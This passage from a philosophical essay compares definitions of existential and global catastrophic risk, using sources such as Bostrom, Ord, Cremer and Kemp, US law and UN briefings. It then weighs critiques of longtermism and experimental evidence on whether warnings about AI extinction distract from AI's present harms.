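More recently, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reported five online studies run between 2022 and 2024. In two American samples of 185 and 251 people and a Chinese sample of 143, between 66 and 70 per cent said extinction within a hundred years would be bad, between 6 and 10 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first two concern more than the deaths themselves, but neither requires a posthuman future.

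People also gave extinction a surprisingly high probability. The median estimate for the next hundred years was 5 per cent in the United States, and for this century it was 15 per cent in China. Yet when asked how likely extinction must be for its prevention to become society's highest priority, people gave median answers of 30 and 40 per cent. Someone who followed Bostrom's maxipok rule would make prevention the highest priority at a far lower probability.

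People's answers also depend greatly on how researchers ask the question. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed with the stand-alone statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. When the other American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but didn't change how participants would divide resources between extinction and other problems. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants took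 a short course in expected value and were told to apply it, but this didn't change their priorities either.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson about expected value to extinction, or may already have been reasoning in roughly this way. The results therefore don't establish that people understand expected value and reject it as a guide to extinction. On similar scales from −3 to 3, participants who had received no intervention leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in one experiment (0.54) and slightly towards other issues in the other (−0.68), so the experiments don't show a settled public view of how to divide the money.

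### What opinion can show about a definition

No survey could show whether a posthuman civilisation would be better than the fair society. Even if 90 per cent of people preferred the fair society, the other 10 per cent might have the better arguments. Bostrom's definition concerns *desirable* development, and what people desire is at most evidence of what is desirable.

Opinion matters more directly to a definition like Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, which measures loss by whatever we care about. If "we" are the people alive today, then applying the definition includes finding out what they care about. Surveys can also correct claims about what everybody thinks. About four in five members of the British and American public did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked the plain question, and anyone who calls that view common sense has to explain why. The claim that the techno-utopian approach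 is rare also needs survey evidence, and Cremer and Kemp say only that it is *likely* to be rare.

Longtermists can object that a survey of living people leaves out almost everyone whose interests are at stake. But we can't survey future people, so anyone who speaks for them has to guess what they would want. Bostrom might guess that they would be grateful for the chance to become posthuman, though people in the fair society might be just as grateful that nobody had pushed them to become posthuman. Total utilitarians and their critics also disagree about whether we owe anything to people who will exist only if we choose one future over another.

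Public opinion also bears on who may act. Scholars can write about settling space without majority support, but a government that restricted people's freedom to protect that possibility would have to justify the restrictions to them, and it could hardly do so by citing a moral theory that most of them reject. For such decisions, Cremer and Kemp want public deliberation as well as surveys, which seems sensible given how much people's answers change when they learn one more fact.

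### Security first, values later

Ord's approach may avoid much of this dispute. As Cremer and Kemp describe it, he takes humanity's potential to be all the futures open to it, and he does not ask us to choose among them yet. He thinks we should first reach "existential security", in which existential risks are as low as we can make them. "If we steer humanity to a place of safety," he writes, "we will have time to think". We would then begin a "Long Reflection", a patient, collective discussion of what humanity's potential is.

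Cremer and Kemp object that this puts things in the wrong order. We can't tell what threatens our potential until we know what our potential is, and the Long Reflection is supposed to work that out. We also couldn't tell when we had reached existential security, since we wouldn't have a complete list of the risks to remove.

They give the best reply themselves, which is that we don't need a full theory of value to see that some outcomes would be terrible on almost any theory. An asteroid that killed everyone would end happiness, justice and the search for knowledge. People who disagree about which of these matters most can agree to deflect the asteroid and argue about the rest afterwards. They can also agree to prevent a cruel tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. So it isn't circular to protect against these outcomes first and use the time gained to think about the others.

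The reply doesn't cover every case that Bostrom or Ord would include. Ord, for example, counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp ask why someone who values virtue, freedom or equality should agree. One answer is that foragers could not deflect an asteroid, and the Earth could feed far fewer people without farming. That matters to anyone who cares how long humanity lasts or how many people get to live. It may not persuade someone who thinks that a few million people living as equals would be a good future for as long as it lasted.

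Reducing risk can also force a choice between values before the reflection begins. Bostrom has argued that the world may need extensive surveillance and policing to stop small groups from using future technologies to cause a catastrophe. Someone who fears an engineered plague would see this as security, but someone who fears a permanent police state would see it as one of the dangers to prevent. Similarly, a transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a threat, while others may see it as a relief.

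Cremer and Kemp think Ord's own advice shows the problem. *The Precipice* ranks AI as the greatest source of existential risk this century, yet it recommends research into safe forms of advanced AI instead of delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp note that people in the same field are often more willing to ban dangerous biological research. They suggest this could be because such bans seem more feasible, or because advanced AI, unlike dangerous virus experiments, is central to the techno-utopian future. They lean towards the second explanation but have little evidence that it was Ord's reason.

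Cremer and Kemp also point to the last chapter of Ord's book, which dwells admiringly on transhumanism and expansion into space, as a sign that the neutral word "potential" hides a particular vision. Ord's hope for that future doesn't show that his definition requires it, and he said only that locking in the present state would be a catastrophe *if* our potential greatly exceeds it. But Cremer and Kemp are right that vague wording is a problem. Bostrom's readers can see that he measures loss against technological maturity and can reject that benchmark, while Ord's readers may fill in "potential" with their own hopes and assume that everyone else means the same.

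They propose that researchers separate dangers that nearly everyone would recognise from those that depend on a particular idea of potential, and ideally study extinction and global catastrophe apart from the ethics of a good society. Ord could accept much of this and still want to protect futures whose value is disputed, because if we lose a future before the Long Reflection, nobody can choose it at the end.

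## Definitions by extinction, collapse or number of deaths

Governments and many scientists define existential risk by an observable harm: human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or the death of a certain share of the world's population. They do so because officials who have to estimate how likely a disaster is can't wait for people to agree on what humanity's potential is.

### Extinction in American law

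In December 2022 the United States enacted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The Act, codified in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale. Neither definition refers to humanity's potential or to technological maturity.

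A third definition, enacted by the U.S. Congress, is much looser. It defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" as those that may lead to "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". The *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, as four senators introduced it in June 2022, limited the term to threats that could harm or destroy civilisation "at the global scale" or "lead to human extinction". The enacted definition contains neither phrase. Read literally, it could cover a cyberattack that destroyed the American power grid, even one with no chance of causing extinction. Congress presumably had larger events in mind, since its examples include nuclear war, supervolcanoes and severe global pandemics.

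The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send Congress a report within a year and then every ten years. The U.S. Code requires expert estimates of both global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The narrow definition of existential risk therefore excludes little from the assessment, because a collapse that left survivors would still count as a global catastrophic risk. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use the same two categories in a report written for the research organisation RAND in response to the Act.

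The 30-year period affects the answer as much as the definition does. A 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year would amount to about 3 per cent over 30 years and nearly 10 per cent over a century.

For convenience, some researchers use "existential risk" to mean extinction risk. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) acknowledges that the term usually also covers irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias, but uses it interchangeably with "extinction risk" because the review is about extinction. According to the review, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone and left any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce, and if people failed to understand the threat and respond to it in time.

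Many terrible outcomes don't meet that condition. Greaves describes a war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and never regains advanced technology. She also imagines climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without making humanity die out any sooner. Some readers may feel that "existential" should apply only when something ceases to exist. Greaves has some sympathy with this, but points out that the broader idea would then need a different name and would still need a definition. One could also reply that a flourishing future for humanity does cease to exist in these cases.

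### Extinction or collapse

A definition that includes collapse covers the first of her examples. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) define existential risks as events that could cause "the extinction of humanity or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide" in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note published by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. They adopt this wording for the note and acknowledge that other definitions exist. Sundaram and Mani (2025) quote a similar definition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. That definition includes disasters that kill a large part of the world's population and leave the survivors without the "means to rebuild society to current standards of living".

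These definitions count losses relative to the present. A society that keeps today's technology forever has not collapsed, and its people have today's standard of living, so its failure to advance is not a catastrophe. Someone can use these definitions without having an opinion about posthumans or the settlement of space.

The meaning of collapse is less clear. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines it as a steep decline in a society's capacity to perform essential functions, such as providing food, housing and security. Under this definition, that capacity must fall below a threshold at which the society no longer works. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the worst that climate change might do, defines collapse as political fragmentation or state failure together with a fairly rapid, lasting and significant loss of capital and of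 the system's identity.

Suppose a nuclear war kills nine people in ten. A century later, the survivors farm by hand but feed, house and protect themselves well. The collapse is arguably over on the first account, because their society performs its essential functions again. By the Future of Life Institute's standard they have not recovered, and if they never can, the war was an existential catastrophe. Whether the war qualifies again depends on what counts as recovery, and also on whether the collapse is irreversible, which nobody can observe.

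### Counting deaths

The number of deaths is easier to establish, at least roughly. Writers mostly use death thresholds to define global catastrophic risk and reserve "existential risk" for something worse, although *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that the two terms can also be used as synonyms.

Sundaram and Mani trace how the threshold for a global catastrophe has changed. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. Baum and Handoh later defined a global catastrophe without a number, as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. Their definition is closer to what makes such events frightening, but it is harder to apply, because researchers would first have to work out how much the system can withstand. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation suggested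 a loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, a threshold many researchers have since adopted.

By the first threshold, global catastrophes are fairly common. COVID-19 may have qualified, since estimates of its death toll range from about 7 million to as many as 20 million. The influenza pandemic of 1918 did if the highest estimate, 100 million deaths, is right. But that was 5.4 per cent of the people then alive, well short of the second threshold of ten per cent. Stauffer and colleagues write that a global catastrophe would have to be at least 100 times as large as COVID-19. This fits the lower estimates of COVID-19's death toll, but ten per cent of eight billion people is 800 million, which is 40 times the highest estimate.

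Kemp and colleagues define global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing 25 per cent of the world's population, and "global decimation risk" as the probability of losing at least 10 per cent. Under both definitions, the deaths must occur within a stated period of years or decades and coincide with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. A disease that killed a quarter of humanity over three centuries would therefore not count, nor would one that left every critical system working.

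They call these percentages partly arbitrary and offer them as rules of thumb. They mean 10 per cent to mark a loss that has a precedent and 25 per cent to mark one that does not. But Sundaram and Mani cite estimates that the Black Death killed over half the world's population. If those were right, a loss of 25 per cent would have a precedent too.

Kemp and colleagues also distinguish extinction risk from extinction threats. Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a given period, from any cause. An extinction threat is a plausible and significant contributor to that probability. Climate change could therefore be an extinction threat even if it would never kill everyone by itself. For instance, it might prevent people from recovering from a nuclear war. They call this a latent risk, one that is dormant until conditions change.

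### Five cases

In 2019 Torres compared five definitions of existential risk, which Sundaram and Mani list. The table applies them, along with the two death thresholds, to five cases:

- An asteroid kills everyone.
- A dictatorship takes over the world with few deaths, makes most people's lives miserable and can never be overthrown.
- A pandemic kills 20 per cent of the world's people and badly disrupts food supplies, but civilisation recovers within fifty years.
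- A fair and peaceful society stays at today's technology for as long as the Earth remains habitable.
- People freely stop having children, and conscious machines with equally good lives take their place.

"Human" here means *Homo sapiens*, and the future is assumed to be worth having.

| Definition | Asteroid | Dictatorship | Pandemic | Stagnation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
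| Human extinction or irreversible collapse | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of potential | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if potential requires technological maturity | Yes |
| Crushing harm to all or almost all generations | Yes | Yes | No | No, if we compare it with life today | No |
| Significant loss of expected value | Yes | Yes | No, if recovery was always likely | Depends on how good other futures would be | No |
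| At least 10 per cent of the population killed | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 25 per cent of the population lost, with critical systems severely disrupted | Yes | No | No | No | No |

If "human" included our machine successors, as it does for Bostrom, the first three answers in the last column would be "no".

Definitions based on deaths can exclude the dictatorship, even though billions of people in every generation might live in misery. If the takeover kills only a few thousand people, it falls below both death thresholds. Adding collapse as a criterion doesn't help, because a regime that intends to last has every reason to keep the farms and power stations running. A lower threshold wouldn't help much either. The takeover would still fall below the original figure of 10 million deaths, and any figure low enough to include it would also include many ordinary wars.

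The briefing note by Stauffer and colleagues comes close to including the dictatorship but leaves it out. Its definition of global catastrophic risk covers events that kill 10 per cent of people or change humanity's future trajectory, but only if recovery is possible. A permanent dictatorship changes the trajectory but rules out recovery, so it is not a global catastrophe under this definition. It is not an existential one either, because society would still be working. Greaves's example, a permanent reduction in the number of people the Earth can support, could be left out for the same reasons if society kept working. American law does include the dictatorship, since a permanent worldwide tyranny would surely do significant harm to civilisation, but the Act's phrase is vague enough to cover almost anything very bad.

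Torres tentatively concludes that scholars should choose a definition to suit the context. "Human extinction or civilizational collapse" may be best for addressing the public, and a significant loss of expected value for establishing the field as a serious area of science and philosophy. This choice helps with clarity, since most people know roughly what a collapse is and few are familiar with expected value. But only the second definition includes a permanent dictatorship, so a probability calculated under one definition can mislead people who have the other in mind. If researchers put the chance of extinction at 3 per cent, of irreversible collapse at 2 per cent and of a permanent dictatorship at 5 per cent, with no overlap, they could report an existential risk of 10 per cent. An audience that took this to mean extinction or collapse would think those outcomes twice as likely as the researchers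 do.

### Are these definitions free of values?

Greaves's point that a descriptive definition still reflects its author's values also applies to death thresholds. Researchers count human deaths, rather than some other loss, because they think human deaths matter. They leave out animals, which a different threshold could include.

This objection is weaker against a death threshold than against technological maturity, since nearly everyone would think 800 million deaths terrible. But a death count leaves out some things people care about almost as widely, such as freedom.

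The term can also carry a moral judgement that its definition doesn't include. *The need for a new narrative*, a paper contributed to the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, argues that existential risks "should not, by definition, be traded off against other objectives". Defining existential risk as a chance of extinction or collapse doesn't establish this, because giving even the smallest such chance priority over everything else still requires a moral argument. The rule also wouldn't help a government choose between two existential risks if it could afford to reduce only one.

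### Separating the science from the ethics

Cremer and Kemp accept that values matter but want researchers to deal with them separately. They would divide the subject into four parts. Extinction ethics would cover the moral implications of human extinction, and existential ethics those of different forms of society. The analysis of extinction risk and the analysis of global catastrophic risk would cover how such events could happen and how likely they are.

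For a possible engineered pandemic, scientists studying extinction risk would estimate the chance that it kills everyone, including people in remote places. Those studying catastrophic risk would estimate the chance that it kills, say, a quarter of the population and cuts off food supplies. Researchers in extinction ethics would ask whether the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of nearly everyone. If the survivors might end up in a stable farming society, researchers in existential ethics would ask whether that was a good way for people to live. A transhumanist and someone who distrusts technology could use the same risk estimates even if they disagreed about whether the farming society was a good way to live.

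*Climate Endgame*, which Kemp also co-wrote, puts this into practice. Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition, based on the loss of long-term potential, "deeply ambiguous" and say that making it precise would require society to discuss its long-term values. They welcome that discussion but think scientists can study how climate change could lead to mass death without waiting for it.

This division works less well for the permanent dictatorship. Existential ethics can consider how bad such a society would be, but someone also has to investigate the empirical questions of how a regime could become permanent and how likely that is. Those questions belong in the study of global catastrophe only if "catastrophe" covers more than deaths and broken supply systems.

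### How a hazard becomes a catastrophe

The definitions so far all concern the outcome. Disaster researchers more often begin with how an outcome comes about, which they divide into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a volcanic eruption, the hazard is the eruption with its ash and gas. Exposure is who and what is in harm's way, such as the crops under a darkened sky. Vulnerability is whatever makes them easier to harm, such as low food stocks.

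In 2018 Liu, Lauta and Maas applied this approach to existential risk. Sundaram and Mani explain that they start from the standard equation

Hazard × Vulnerability = Risk

and suggest that either factor can be "existential". An asteroid might be large enough to kill almost everyone however well they had prepared. But a moderate hazard could also be disastrous for a world that depended on a single fragile system. The equation also suggests a remedy for hazards that nobody can prevent. People can't stop a volcano from erupting, but if they halved their vulnerability to it, they would halve the risk.

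Avin and colleagues, also in 2018, proposed classifying global catastrophic risks by three features: the critical system that fails, the way the harm spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. In their asteroid example, people lack the technology to prevent the impact, dust spreads the harm far beyond the crater, and food production fails because the dust blocks sunlight. A catastrophe requires all three, so people could avert it by deflecting the asteroid or growing food without much sunlight.

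Classifying risks this way shows connections that a list of final outcomes would hide. A nuclear war could also block sunlight and disrupt food production, so a food reserve would help against both dangers. Sundaram and Mani describe a related 2021 volcano study that identified "pinch points", regions where important shipping lanes, submarine cables and other systems come together near volcanoes. An eruption there might cause failures around the world even if it were much smaller than a supervolcano's.

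Stauffer and colleagues used a similar approach to decide which hazards deserve attention. They began with a UN list of 302 hazards and asked experts which could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. They used 254 survey responses, a literature review and two expert consultations to identify ten, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter and international armed conflict. They treated climate change and artificial intelligence separately, as processes that could create other hazards or make them worse.

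Collapse and extinction can also be stages in the same process. In 2013 Tonn and Stiefel described a path to extinction that begins with the destruction of the world's oil resources. Food and health systems fail, and starvation and disease greatly reduce the population. The survivors lose their technology and retreat into separate enclaves. The last few people fail to adapt and die in natural disasters. An extinction-only definition places the existential catastrophe at the end of this process, long after the best chances to prevent it.

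These frameworks still need a definition of how much must go wrong before a failure counts as a catastrophe, which Avin and colleagues' three features don't provide. The fair society that stays at today's technology has no failing system to classify, so a researcher who thinks it has suffered an existential catastrophe must be using some other definition.

Estimates of volcanic risk can differ widely because they measure different things. Ord puts the chance that a supervolcano will cause an existential catastrophe this century, destroying humanity's long-term potential, at about 1 in 10,000. Sundaram and Mani contrast this with work by Cassidy and Mani, who estimate a chance of up to 1 in 6 that an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation will occur this century, and who warn that underestimates lead governments to neglect the danger. Both estimates could be right if only about one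 such eruption in 1,700 destroyed humanity's long-term potential. To find out whether that is plausible, researchers would have to study how well the world's food, transport and communications systems would survive the eruption, and how well people could recover if those systems failed.

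## The objection that living people's ordinary interests drop out

A famine that killed ten million people would not be an existential catastrophe on any standard definition unless it did lasting damage to humanity's future. A world war from which civilisation recovered would not be one either. Critics conclude that people who think in these terms lose sight of ordinary suffering. Some object that comparing everything with the whole of the future makes real disasters look trivial. Others say that living people come to matter mainly as a means to later beings, or that warnings about the far future draw attention and money away from present harms.

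Critics often make these charges together, but each needs its own evidence. A philosopher could write dismissively about past disasters without diverting any money from relief for present ones, and a charity could neglect the poor even if its managers valued every living person for their own sake.

### "Mere ripples"

Bostrom argued in 2002 that our intuitions are a poor guide to existential risks because people formed them by trial and error with smaller dangers, such as poisonous foods, car accidents, the Black Death, AIDS and the two world wars. He called such events tragic for the people immediately affected, but wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In his view, they had made little difference to the sum of human happiness and suffering, and had not settled our fate as a species in the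 long run.

The remark about suffering is plausible only if the total covers a very long period. The Black Death killed a large share of Europe's people, so it must have greatly changed the sum of happiness and suffering in the fourteenth century. The remark about our fate may be right, but we can't check it because we don't know how history would have gone without the plague.

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods criticise the passage in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They also quote Bostrom's caption to a graph of world population since 1900 in his 2013 paper, where he observes that the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". Schuster and Woods object that Bostrom has turned humanity into a data point and then used its growth to confirm that none of these events was existential. The world soon had more people than before the Holocaust,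 but a population graph leaves out lasting losses such as the destruction of eastern Europe's Jewish communities.

Schuster and Woods's main example is genocide. Bostrom places it among local risks in his grid of risks and notes that it has annihilated several Indigenous nations. Schuster and Woods think this sets the threshold for an existential risk far too high. They call his position callous and say it comes "dangerously close to rationalizing" the suffering of oppressed peoples on the grounds that some part of humanity would survive.

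Some of this criticism misreads Bostrom. Schuster and Woods suggest that he treats such violence as endurable, but his grid lists genocide as terminal, in the same column as existential risk, and the two differ only in how many people they threaten. He also writes that calling a risk endurable is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". Schuster and Woods also claim that only an event that left nobody alive to verify it could qualify as existential, but they overlook the permanent tyrannies and other outcomes with survivors that Bostrom includes.

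Schuster and Woods have a better argument that genocide fits Bostrom's own definition. Its perpetrators want to eliminate some ways of being human permanently. They draw on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote that totalitarian ideologies aim at "the transformation of human nature itself". When a people dies, its language, laws and knowledge may die too, and no later civilisation can bring them all back, so humanity permanently loses something it could have had. But Bostrom also requires the loss to be drastic, and most of what humanity could achieve has remained possible after past genocides. Genocide therefore falls outside the definition, though its repeated occurrence is good evidence that some future regime might attempt it on a larger scale.

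Leaving genocide out of the category of existential risk doesn't by itself make it less important. Bostrom's remark about endurable risks is therefore a good defence of his classification, but a weaker defence of maxipok, his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Someone who spent an altruistic budget by that rule would not use it to prevent a genocide unless doing so also made an existential catastrophe less likely.

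Schuster and Woods also disagree with Bostrom about what scholars have neglected. Bostrom complained in 2013 that a search of the database Scopus found 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. They conclude that writers on existential risk have ignored a large body of relevant work. Their criticism seems fair, although Bostrom could use the same numbers to argue that another paper on extinction would add more than another on genocide.

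### Peoples whose world has already ended

Bostrom says that there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from a comet or asteroid impact. The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, whom Schuster and Woods quote, objects to treating the present as unprecedented in this way. He writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured under colonialism the hardships that many other people dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, species loss, economic crashes, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. Many Indigenous people therefore see themselves as living after an apocalypse. Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury similarly argued in 2020 that some peoples have already lived through the end of their world.

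Bostrom can accept that these worlds ended. His word "terminal" covers the destruction of a people. He can still want a separate term for the loss of everyone, because survivors and outsiders can remember a destroyed people and perhaps rebuild some of what it had, but no human could do either after human extinction.

The criticism is more damaging to the claim that we have no experience to learn from. The claim is true of extinction but not of social collapse. Some communities have kept their languages and ways of cooperating after losing their land, their livelihoods and most of their members. Whyte thinks that calling the present unprecedented diminishes what these communities know about survival. Their knowledge is useful for estimating whether humanity could recover from a collapse, though it is imperfect evidence because a worldwide collapse would leave no working economy elsewhere to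 trade with.

It also matters whose recovery counts. The world economy grew after the conquest of the Americas, so humanity as a whole could be said to have recovered, but many of the conquered peoples did not. Similarly, if a future war destroyed half the world's cultures and the other half went on to reach technological maturity and use it well, the war would not be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's 2013 definition. Someone who cares about the lost cultures has to count that loss separately.

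### Containers and stepping stones

Cremer and Kemp argue that total utilitarianism treats people as "containers" of value. On that view, the total amount of well-being matters, but who has it does not. Suppose an epidemic kills a million people, and as a result a million others are born later whose lives contain as much happiness as the victims lost. Leaving aside pain and grief, a total utilitarian would say that the world is no worse. Most of us would say that the people who died lost something that the later births don't give back to them.

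Cremer and Kemp raise a separate objection to transhumanism, which they say treats humans as a "stepping stone" to posthumans. On that view, humans matter for what they lead to, whereas treating people as containers of value makes any two who hold the same amount matter equally.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary cites a longtermist's argument that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving lives in poor countries, because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and economically productive. A farmer in a poor country and an engineer in a rich one may count equally if we consider only the well-being in each person's own life, but not once we add what each is likely to contribute to the far future.

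Crary also thinks that longtermists let "the sheer number of prospective people" drown out current moral problems. She points to books by Ord and MacAskill that ask whether climate change would cause extinction or would "only" kill billions and leave small groups of survivors who might eventually flourish. She argues that if avoiding extinction mattered as much as longtermists say, it would justify almost any means, including steps that killed millions. She accepts that not all longtermists contemplate such steps and that some oppose them, but she finds few safeguards against them in longtermist reasoning.

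Defenders reply that they count present and future people alike, so a child born in a thousand years matters as much as a child born today, but no more. They value each life for the sake of the person living it, so they treat nobody merely as a means. They can add that the definitions don't say what makes a catastrophe bad for its victims. Cremer and Kemp write that, on the usual definitions, the tragedy to avert is the loss of future value rather than the suffering or loss of existing people. But a definition can pick out an event by one feature without implying that its other features don't matter. Doctors, for example, identify a stroke by interrupted blood flow to the brain, though the patient may care more about losing speech.

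This is a good answer to the charge that longtermists don't value living people. It does much less to stop large numbers from outweighing those people's interests. In a 2013 passage that Cremer and Kemp quote, Bostrom wrote that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a greater expected value than any "ordinary" good, such as saving a billion lives. Someone who accepted this could respect every living person and still hardly ever have a reason to act for the sake of living people in particular. Cremer and Kemp complain that strong longtermists have no principled guidance on when to put living people first.

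A longtermist could add such guidance, for example by holding that we may not kill or deceive people for the sake of the future, or that governments owe something special to their own citizens. Maxipok allows such additions because it is a rule of thumb. Rules against killing and deceiving would forbid the steps that Crary fears, but they would not settle how much help the living are owed, which is the question a donor faces when choosing between malaria nets and research on extinction.

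Crary rejects the method of calculation itself, so extra rules would not satisfy her. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, has suggested turning back to present suffering. He reasons that if we live at a turning point in history, helping people out of poverty is as likely to improve the future as almost anything else, and if we don't, it will still have done good. Crary replies that Singer still tries to measure well-being from no particular standpoint. She thinks this hides injustice, because we can't see what is wrong with how climate damage falls on Indigenous and racialised groups without knowing the history that made them vulnerable. In her view, the debate about whether adding happy people improves the world rests on the same mistake, and philosophers should abandon it.

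She is right that a sum of well-being leaves out who wronged whom. Sums can still be useful, since a government with money for one flood barrier has good reason to ask how many people each site would protect. But anyone who accepts her view in full has no use for a definition based on lost expected value. They could still use "existential risk" to mean the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse, which doesn't require adding up well-being.

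### The dispute over AI

Whether concern about the far future takes attention from the present is partly an empirical question, and most of the evidence is about AI. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, also from 2023, held that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice" to people whom AI already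 affects. Its examples of present damage include the water that data centres use for cooling, an estimated 360,000 gallons a day for a medium-sized one.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that we can care about both kinds of risk, and that regulators need to deal with both. His title is a slogan for a safety principle: the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. He compared AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. NASA's managers had said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. With eight billion lives at stake, Price suggests that even the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in ten million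 flights, would be a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, so anyone who wants to set the danger aside has to meet a very high standard of proof.

His argument counts against telling people to stop talking about extinction, but it doesn't show how much of a limited budget the risk should get. A risk worth taking seriously can still receive too large a share of the money or of politicians' time.

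### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present problems. They ran three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. Others read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

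In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In the first and third experiments, the existential headlines made people think AI was more able to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives p-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

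| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
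| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the first change is statistically significant, and it goes against the distraction claim, because people who read about catastrophe thought AI *more* capable of immediate harm. The fall in perceived impact in the second experiment supports the claim but narrowly misses significance. The third experiment, which had more participants, did not replicate the fall.

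Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, which is more cautious than their paper's title. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

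That reads too much into the results, because participants saw five headlines once, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants could also rate everything as important, whereas a minister or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. When asked to rank issues, Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues saw preventing extinction as a priority but did not put it above all others.

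The experiments suggest that anyone who wants to alarm the public about AI might do better to talk about the present. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view after testing messages on 1,063 people. They report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure.

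### Budgets and laws

The survey evidence has little bearing on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the debate, argues that the experiments count against a simple form of distraction in individuals but leave open who sets the agenda, who gets funding, whose expertise counts and what regulators look at. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

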